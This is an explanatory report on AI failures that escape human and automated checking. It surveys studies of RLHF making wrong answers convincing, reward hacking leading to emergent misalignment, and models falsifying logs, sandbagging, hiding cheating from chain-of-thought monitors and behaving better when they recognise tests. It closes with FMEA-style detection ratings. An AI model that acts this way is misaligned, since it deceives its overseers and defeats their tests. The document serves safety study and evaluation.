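There is good evidence that people systematically overlook some problems. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes led models to agree with users at the expense of truth. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks became denser, and let well-written wrong answers pass.

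The claim that training selects for such problems is less certain, and the software example makes it look stronger than it is. Deleting an error message is nearly always easier than fixing the fault, so the developers have a reason to cheat. On some tasks, though, a language model may learn to be right more easily than to be convincing.

Hidden problems may also come to light later. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Raters reward flattery, but in this case it was obvious enough for the company to act. One case can't show how many less obvious problems remained.

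### An experiment on misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a Python program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

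The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and the other from general ratings of chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
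|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, although the models' accuracy barely changed. The last two columns include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise.

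Less careful checking doesn't explain it either. The evaluators didn't know which model had written an answer, so they couldn't have trusted the trained one more. For most of the sample, the researchers also kept the balance of right and wrong answers equal, so errors didn't become rarer. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

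Training changed the wrong answers. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. In one programming problem, a cinema clerk with no money has to give change to a queue of customers. The original model's program looked back at the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and an evaluator easily spotted the flaw. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it didn't have that flaw and passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

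### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the experiment and found serious problems in its code. The code cut the passages so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage, so the model was not penalized for wrong answers. Under these conditions, the model could only learn to be persuasive. It chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

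Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model and giving the full passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy but perhaps not all of the original result.

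Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software often cuts long texts and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise. They also said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That comparison has some merit, but a hurried reader can still look up a quotation, while a reward model without the passage can't. Neither point justifies describing the training as standard practice, as the original article did without mentioning the missing text.

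Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing their model's remaining errors were. But accuracy rose so much that evaluators might miss fewer errors even if the remaining ones were more convincing. If evaluators had accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training, as in the original study, they would have missed about 24 errors per 100 questions. Training left only 28 wrong answers per 100, so evaluators would have to accept over 85% of them to miss more than 24. At the 70.2% that Wen and colleagues measured, they would miss about 20.

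The programming result is more reliable. The software truncated about a third of the problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The reward was also openly weak, since a program had to pass only two easy tests, regardless of its results on the other 30 or so.

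Both studies fit the rule that training turns obvious errors into convincing ones when the model can't produce right answers and the rater or test is easy to satisfy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, gives an example from mathematics. If a model can't yet solve the problems but gets some reward for putting a number in the answer box, it learns to fill in the box while its accuracy stays near zero. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of human approval, accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased far less.

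### Wrong answers in place of refusals

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on questions of varying difficulty in five areas: addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting data. They sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which included refusals and text that didn't answer the question. Some models were "raw", meaning trained only to predict text, and developers had "shaped" the others with instructions, human feedback or filters.

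Shaped models gave more correct answers than raw ones, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Models also did not reliably avoid more questions as difficulty increased, so a user could not count on a refusal when a question was too hard.

In a separate study, people judged whether models' responses were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They reliably caught wrong answers only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking takes little effort. They often accepted wrong answers to hard questions, even though they could tell the questions were hard. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields.

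The results show conversion, because wrong answers that people often missed replaced failures that anyone would notice. But when the raw models didn't answer, much of their output was useless text rather than a considered refusal, and shaping also gave users more correct answers. Zhou and colleagues reported how often people missed errors at each level of difficulty, but not whether people missed more of them after shaping, so the results don't show that wrong answers became more convincing.

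Human approval can't be the only cause, because the shaped BLOOM models followed the same pattern after learning from worked tasks with no human ratings. Wrong answers also became more common among raw models with size alone. A model that learns to answer in the expected form will answer more questions, including those it can't get right.

The newest models in the study date from mid-2023. Any such study has to settle on a fixed set of models, as an expert told Science Media Centre Spain. Zhou and colleagues later posted dozens of examples of similar faults in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because these examples were selected, they show that the faults still occurred but not how often.

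### Rewards that a program can check

Developers now also train models on problems with known answers, such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the result instead of a human rater. A wrong answer then gets no reward, however persuasive it is. But a refusal usually gets no reward either, so a model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) measured the effect on four small models by giving them problems with missing or contradictory information. The training reduced refusals by more than 80% in some cases. In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The original problem says the numbers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that detail the problem has no single answer, but a trained model assumed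 there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

A user could easily miss this error, because the answer passes an obvious check. The numbers from 27 to 44 without 37 do average 35 7/17. The numbers from 1 to 69 without 7 have the same average, but only someone who looks for a second solution will find it.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know". After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 90% of the unanswerable test problems, up from 2%. Its accuracy on five sets of solvable problems fell by 0 to 7 percentage points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still declined only 1% of the unanswerable problems.

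Large models also lose refusals. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on questions they should have declined, and found that training for reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average. Larger models did little better. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often encode internally that a problem has no solution but leave this out of their answers. If so, they already have the information needed to refuse, which may be why including a few unanswerable problems in training helps so much.

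Training on correctness can also leave errors that are harder to catch. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer questions about images. They had first asked volunteers to judge claims about the images, and called a false claim obvious if at least four in five people caught it within 20 seconds. They called it elusive if most people missed it, or if only three in five caught it and typically took more than 12 seconds. For example, calling a cloudy sky clear is an obvious error, and wrongly calling a boat wooden is an elusive one.

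Training cut LLaVA-OneVision's wrong answers by 58% on the obvious items and by 36% on the elusive ones. Elusive errors therefore made up a larger share of the remaining errors, even though there were fewer of them. In a separate test, ten people judged false statements from the same model's image descriptions without knowing which version had written them. They caught 70% of the original model's false statements and 60% of the trained model's.

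Whether people would miss more errors in total depends on the task. On the image questions, Pang and colleagues estimated risk by multiplying the chance of a wrong answer by the share of people who misjudged that item, a measure close to this reference's count of missed failures. The estimate fell by 28% to 37% in the three models. But it wouldn't show conversion, because it assumes that each item stays as hard to check as before.

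The outcome may be worse for image descriptions. On a standard test, training barely changed the share of LLaVA-OneVision's descriptions that mentioned an absent object, from 29.6% to 28.8%. If people caught those errors at the rates in the ten-person test, they would miss about 9 per 100 descriptions before training and 12 after. The lower catch rate could therefore outweigh the gain in accuracy, though this estimate combines two different sets of images and relies on very few judges.

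As a remedy, the researchers penalise wrong answers more heavily on items that people find hard to judge. With this change, the judges caught 77.2% of LLaVA-OneVision's false statements, and the model's accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training (79.0% compared with 77.3%). The method requires human judgements for each training item, and nobody has tested it on models as large as the leading commercial ones.

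The best-supported change across these studies is that models give wrong answers to questions they would previously have refused to answer. This happens with and without human raters, which undermines Wentworth's claim that RLHF is unique in hiding problems. There is less evidence that training makes wrong answers more convincing, and most of it comes from Wen and colleagues' programming task. None of the studies tested whether people check answers less carefully as a model improves.

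### Critics that help raters

If raters reward the errors they miss, helping them miss fewer should improve the training. One approach is to have a second model, a critic, point out possible faults in an answer before the person rates it. In the example at the start of this section, a critic that raised the catch rate for subtle errors from 30% to 95% would reduce the approval rate for those errors from 70% to 5%. A model that doesn't know the answer would then do better to refuse, since refusals have a 10% approval rate.

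Other forms of help include test cases written by a model, breaking a task into smaller parts, and debates in which two models argue for different answers. Results for debate are mixed. Wen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, and a 2024 study in which debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. They also note that most of this work, apart from a 2022 study of critics by Saunders and colleagues, did not test the methods on subtle, misleading errors, where raters need the most help.

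A critic can also mislead raters. Pang and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues in which explanations from a language model helped people check claims faster but misled them when the explanations were wrong. A rater who relies on a critic may also stop looking for faults that aren't in the critique.

Training against a critic creates the same incentive as training against a person, because the model gains from errors that both the critic and the person miss. Baker and colleagues found this with a monitor, a model that reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Training the agent to satisfy the monitor could improve its work, but it also taught the agent to hide its cheating. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping one critic out of training and using it to check the finished model, much as hidden tests catch faulty code that passed the visible ones.

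## Safety training that works in some settings and not in others

Safety training rewards good behaviour on the prompts that developers choose. If they choose only chat questions, the model may learn to behave well in chats, but nothing in the training corrects what it does when a company gives it an email account and a list of tasks. If the developers then test it with more chat questions, the model passes without hiding anything, because the test leaves out the same situations as the training.

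*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examines how training a model on responses that are right in one context can lead it to repeat them in contexts where they are wrong. To take an invented example, a model trained to write film stunt scenes without safety warnings might also omit them when a real climber asks for advice.

A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises the test, which again makes the measured rate of misbehaviour too low. The same model can also have good behaviour that depends on the setting, but different experiments detect the two problems. Researchers can detect a response to being tested by adding a line that says the task is a test, changing nothing else, and checking whether the model behaves better. To detect dependence on the setting, they can move the same temptation from a chat to an agent task, keep every sign of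 a test in place, and check whether the model behaves worse.

### Cheating on code that led to other misbehaviour

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the effect of safety training depends on the setting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means getting the reward for a task without doing it. The researchers gave a model coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that it could pass by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran. They revealed the cheats through hints in the prompt or made-up articles added to the model's earlier training. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model whenever a cheat worked.

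After the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that pretraining text leads models to associate cheating with other misconduct, so a model that learns to cheat also starts to misbehave in those other ways.

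In some of the tests, the model acts as an agent. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) adapted one of these from the Anthropic study. In it, the model is a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand the assistant's role if one more human manager is found to have broken financial rules. The model can invent a violation.

Anthropic then gave the cheating model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, rewarding answers that people approve of. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misbehaviour remained on some agent tasks.

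So at least 30% of the misbehaviour on agent tasks had gone too, and the training did not turn chat failures into agent failures. It removed all the misbehaviour that chat tests could find and less of the rest, so what remained was all of a kind that those tests miss (a composition shift). A developer with only chat tests would have known before the training that the model misbehaved, but would have found nothing afterwards. Memory chips that correct their own errors can hide a fault in the same way. This is close to what Wentworth feared from training on human approval, although here an agent test would still have revealed the problem.

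Three remedies worked in Anthropic's experiments: preventing the cheating, using more varied prompts in the safety training, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that says cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but it doesn't learn to do so against its developers' wishes. Inoculation prompting reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

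Preventing the cheating is the most direct remedy, but it takes constant work. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a technical report on a model trained by reinforcement learning, cites the Anthropic result as a reason for auditing the training tasks. The developers checked the tasks before training, but still merged 305 fixes during the run as the model found new ways to earn reward. Some of the flaws were in public collections such as SWE-Gym, which left the correct solution in a project's history, where a model could look it up.

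### Replications with open models

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but the broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, changed little when it learned the cheats from its prompt. A small Olmo model, one of the worst cases, framed its human colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of open-ended questions. Someone who had only chatted with it would have had little reason to worry.

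Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would normally fail. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned across a range of evaluations. Models trained with inoculation prompting also cheated, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in their models, so its effect may depend on the model or the details of training.

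Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 made-up documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this view. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat on the coding problems, its combined misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents.

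Part of the difference came from the documents, which made the model misbehave in one scenario before the coding training began. The result held when the researchers left that scenario out. A developer who had only asked the model what it believed would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

### Remedies that leave the problem in particular settings

Bad training examples usually slip in among many good ones, and Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of such a mix. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, and its answers were harmless when a user said they were bored on a road trip. But when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

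In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were programs with security flaws and the rest were helpful chat answers. Fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. In an earlier study, GPT-4o models trained only on the flawed programs gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled code. On these figures, adding good examples cut misaligned answers by at least 98% in the setting that developers normally test and by about two-thirds in the setting that resembled the bad data. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different prompts.

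Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on ordinary questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. In experiments with small models, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) found that some harmful data has little effect alone, but adding clean data to it can create misbehaviour that appears only in some settings.

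Inoculation prompting can also leave behavior that appears only with certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that teaches GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question asks for a certain answer format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format. Most of the inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the inoculation prompt back in. Some models also gave the name Hitler after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

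The remedy made the misbehaviour about three times as common in that one setting. If it were near zero elsewhere, the total would rise only when more than about 31% of the relevant conversations included the inoculation prompt. Ordinary users have no reason to write that prompt, so the total probably fell, but a tester would now have to guess the right words to find the remaining misbehaviour.

Anthropic's version of inoculation prompting seems to leave less misaligned behavior after training, and Dubiński and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts, whereas many of the models in these experiments learned from text by other models. When GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions from its own text, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when it learned from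 another model's text. Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning during training. Including reasoning in the training data reduced the rate for another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, from 18.4% to 3.1%. Finally, cheating on a coding test may be less closely linked to other misconduct than a Nazi persona is.

Standard benchmarks are poor at detecting misbehaviour that depends on the setting. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compares several fine-tuned models whose scores worsened by similar amounts on tests of dangerous knowledge, bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but which misbehaved at clearly different rates as agents. A developer who knew which training examples were bad could write similar test prompts to look for the misbehaviour, but would probably have removed those examples already.

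### Training against covert actions

A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, raised the problem of recognition. The study examined covert actions, in which a model secretly pursues a goal that its developers or users did not intend. In one scenario, a model must record measurements that exceed a required limit, and might falsify the log to avoid a penalty. The researchers trained models including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against such conduct before acting. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought ...* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from around 13% to 0.4%.

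The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. The researchers varied whether the reasoning treated the situation as a test and compared what the models did next. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) summarises the experiment as showing that reasoning about being in a test lowered the rate of covert actions. The researchers therefore concluded that some of the improvement might come from recognising tests and not from better behaviour.

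A more favourable reading is that the behaviour itself also fell, and the size of the drop supports this. Suppose the training changed only how often the model recognised a test. In tests it did not recognise, it would still act covertly at least 13% of the time, since recognition can only have lowered the original average. For the overall rate to be 0.4%, it would have to recognise about 97% of the tests. If it recognised only half, its rate in the other half could be at most 0.8%, well below 13%.

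This calculation has two weaknesses. A model can recognise a test without writing that down, so nobody knows the true share of tests it recognised, and the tests it failed to recognise may have been the least tempting. Even so, recognition alone is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold drop. The experiments on recognition can't show whether the improvement extends to situations unlike the tests.

### Where the recognition comes from

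Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed up the study by examining earlier versions of o3. They found that the model's explicit recognition of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% while OpenAI was training it to be more capable, before any safety training. None of that training used alignment tests. Safety training therefore can't be the only source of recognition, and a developer who leaves it out will still get a model that recognizes some tests.

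They also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work. Metagaming became more common during the same training, but misbehaviour did not fall. In a scenario where a model might give a safety board different answers from the ones it gave in private, the rate of misbehaviour was about the same at the end of training as at the start. A model that thinks about its graders may also guess wrongly about what they want.

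Between the end of that training and o3's release, results on different tests moved in different directions:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Scoring low on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The first row could mean that the model learned to keep honest records for the right reasons, or that it still considers its graders but has stopped writing about them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which. They also warn that penalising signs of misbehaviour in written reasoning may remove the signs without removing the misbehaviour.

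They also ran some of Anthropic's tests for broader misalignment and found none. This does not contradict the Anthropic study, because successful cheating stayed very rare during o3's training.

Evidence from other models is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes behavior. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which writing that they were being tested had little effect on open reasoning models, and another in which it made the Kimi K2.5 model refuse more requests. In their own experiments on six open models, a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity told test prompts from ordinary chats better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it thought it was being tested, and the classifier's scores hardly predicted which answers gave such a sign. The tests and chats came from different collections, so the classifier may partly have picked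 up differences in style. Still, if a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

### Test recognition in current models

Developers now report that their test results are limited because models can recognize when they are being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, added that the model is sometimes aware of being tested without saying so.

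Anthropic has since looked for test recognition in the models' internal activity. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of test recognition to a specific choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the models' behaviour changed as a result. This is a good objection, because a choice shaped by recognition could be better, worse or just different, so the 43% can't be used to correct a measured rate of misbehaviour.

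OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Tasks drawn from real work are probably harder for a model to recognise as tests than invented scenarios, so this is stronger evidence than most, but it covers only one kind of work. A few days after publication, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

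Apollo, which tested Astra before its release, was more doubtful about its own results. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes Apollo's conclusion that, because Astra recognised tests so often, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Such tests are still worth running, since a model that misbehaves even when it recognises a test has a serious problem, but good results are no longer much evidence that a model is safe.

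The most direct way to measure the effect is to run the same task with and without a label. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The label was one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the label | Cheating with the label |
|---|---|---|
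| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The results reflect both recognition and real improvement. The newer model cheated 40% less often than the older one without the label and 87% less often with it, so someone who ran only the labelled version would have measured more than twice the improvement. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

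Fable 5.2 hardly cheated on most tasks in the wider benchmark, and its average rate was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it seemed to misreport its work and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did. If that holds up, easily recognised cheating has fallen while cheating that is harder to spot has stayed about the same. peralice nearly missed the harder-to-spot kind because, where the automatic grader had flagged cheating, Fable 5.2's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. But the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described.

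## Rating and measuring the detectability of AI failures

An engineer using FMEA would give a high detection rating to a failure like Claude Fable 5.2's misleading account of its own code. The traditional next step is to multiply that rating by the ratings for severity and occurrence, and the result can mislead. The trade magazine Quality Digest gives an example of two factory defects with the same risk priority number:

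| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defect | 10 | 8 | 3 | 240 |
| Second defect | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

A factory's products have two common defects. The factory catches almost every case of the first before shipment, but a case that escapes can kill a customer. It catches few cases of the second, which is a minor annoyance at worst.

Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that multiplying the ratings is a mistake because they are ordinal, meaning that they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. For example, the car industry's old occurrence scale gave a 10 to a failure that affected at least half of all items and a 1 to a failure that affected no more than one in 1.5 million. Going from 1 to 10 multiplies the risk priority number by ten, while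 the failure rate rises at least 750,000-fold.

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (Bowles, 2005) adds that the same change in a rating can change the score by very different amounts. Raising the detection rating by one point adds 81 to the score if severity and occurrence are both 9, but only 4 if both are 2. The scores also have large gaps, since only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible.

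A team can validly multiply values that are real quantities. The weighted count of missed failures, Σ λ(1 − d)s, multiplies a rate, a probability and an amount of harm. For teams that have only ratings, Wheeler suggests writing the ratings for severity, frequency and detection side by side, in that order, and sorting the resulting codes. In the legal chatbot example, the invented case becomes 7-7-2 and the misdescribed real case 7-4-8. The risk priority number ranked the misdescribed case higher, but Wheeler's code ranks the invented case higher because it is more frequent, regardless of how easily a lawyer can catch it. A reader of his column pointed out a related weakness, which is that the code ranks 8-1-1 above 7-9-9, although the first failure almost never happens and the second is frequent, nearly as severe and very hard to catch.

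### Severity first, detection last

In the 2019 handbook from AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, severity also has the most influence and detection the least. Teams look up each combination of ratings in a table that gives a high, medium or low action priority. The handbook bases the detection rating on the type of check, and inspection by a person cannot score better than 6.

Quality Digest applies the table to a drilling machine described by the Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo. Workers had to seat a metal flange squarely in a holder, or the holes would end up in the wrong place. The article rates severity at 7, occurrence at 8 and detection at 8, which gives a high priority. The factory then wired the holder, for about $25, so that the drill would not start unless the flange touched all three reference surfaces. According to Shingo, the mounting errors disappeared. The change improves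 the detection rating from 8 to 2, but the priority stays high.

According to the article, this result is justified because workers still have to stop and reposition badly seated flanges. The priority would become low only once a device that pushed each flange into place lowered the occurrence rating to 2 or 3. A physically impossible failure has low priority even if severity and detection are both rated 10.

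Parts of the handbook's approach suit AI well. Putting severity first prevents a deadly failure from ranking low just because it is easy to spot, and the handbook's distrust of human inspection fits the results for people who check AI output. Ranking occurrence above detection is harder to justify for AI. An engineer can shape a part so that it fits only one way round, but nobody has an equivalent fix for a language model's errors in general. Software can rule out links to nonexistent cases, for example, but the model may misdescribe a real case instead, which is a different row of the table.

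Occurrence ratings for AI also tend to come from records of past failures, which include only failures that somebody noticed. A failure that people seldom catch will therefore look rare, and the table gives more weight to that apparent rarity than to the poor detection that caused it.

### A separate rate for hidden failures

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems deal with this problem because a valve that has jammed open looks like a working valve until someone needs to close it. *TPK4120* (Vatn, 2022), a summary of university lectures on reliability, describes the approach of the international standard IEC 61508. A failure is "dangerous" if it would stop the safety system from doing its job. Automatic self-tests reveal some of these failures soon after they happen. The others, called dangerous undetected failures, stay hidden until the next full test or a real emergency, and engineers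 assign them a separate failure rate.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ (tau) the time between full tests. If the valve works just after each test, the chance that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance climbs in a nearly straight line from 0 to λτ and drops back to 0 at the next test. Its average, the probability of failure on demand, is half the peak:

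probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ / 2

Suppose a valve has ten dangerous failures per million hours and its self-test detects nine of them, so λ, the rate of undetected dangerous failures, is one per million hours. With a full test once a year, or every 8,760 hours, the probability that the valve fails in an emergency is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044, or about one in 230. Monthly tests would reduce this to about one in 2,700.

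Now suppose a redesign halves the number of dangerous failures to five per million hours, but the self-test detects only three of those five. A team that tracked only total failures would record an improvement, because the valve breaks half as often. But λ, the rate of undetected dangerous failures, has doubled, and so has the chance that the valve fails in an emergency.

The formula applies to AI safeguards that can silently stop working, such as the component in Wu's incident records that ran in an unfiltered mode for five days. If a filter failed like this about once every 200 days, and its developers tested it every ten days by sending a known bad item through it, it would be off about 2.5% of the time. Testing it daily would reduce that to about 0.25%.

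The formula works less well for a model's own errors because it assumes that parts break at random and that the test reveals every break. If a model misreads a certain kind of court decision, it has done so since its release, and repeating a test that doesn't include that kind of decision will never reveal the error. Vatn notes that IEC 61508 quantifies only random hardware failures. A Norwegian method called PDS adds a separate term, independent of the test interval, for systematic failures. For a language model, that term would probably be the largest.

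### Failure mode tables for AI

Several groups have adapted FMEA to AI, mostly without numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) uses the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The component is a training method such as RLHF, and the cause is that training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. The paper describes the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low, since "by definition, the deception is not obvious". It concludes that the extreme score justifies a large investment in studying the risk further.

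This is one illustrative row in a survey of methods, so the lack of numbers is a minor fault. The appeal to a definition is a bigger problem. If the rating followed from the definition of deception, better testing could never change it, yet a deception that fools someone reading the model's answers may be obvious to someone reading its reasoning.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) has a fuller table, which lists causes, warning signs and controls for 12 failure modes. The warning signs for hallucination are missing citations and contradictions with the source. If an AI cites a court case but misdescribes it, only the second sign would be present, and only someone who reads the case would see it. The hallucination row therefore covers both easy-to-detect and hard-to-detect failures, which would need different detection ratings. The table has no ratings, but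 Pan and colleagues recommend measuring missed serious actions, false alarms and the time taken to detect a problem.

*The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides the process of building a model into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release. One of its failure modes is validating a model on an unrepresentative test set, as when developers test an agent only with chat questions. The template keeps the traditional columns for severity, occurrence, detection and the risk priority number, for each team to fill in. Schmitt and colleagues give no scored example and leave demonstrating the method's benefits to later work.

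None of these three analyses tests whether two teams would give the same AI failure the same detection rating, and there is reason to doubt that they would. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, the average ratings from human experts and language models differed by 2.6 points on the same list of failures. Measured detection rates would give raters a firmer basis for their ratings.

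### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models find errors in the records of other AI agents' work. It used 693 records, 443 of which ended in a wrong answer. The judging model had to decide whether the answer was wrong and, if so, name the step responsible, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer.

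The researchers left out records in which the agent gave up or ran out of time, because those failures are easy to spot. The test therefore covers only less obvious failures. The table gives the share of wrong answers for which models correctly named the step where the agent went wrong. The averages are for five commercial models from 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall result.

| Type of error | Average of five models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Random guess |
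|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 54.9% | 64.4% | 10.3% |
| Wrong information from the user | 47.9% | 50.7% | 7.4% |
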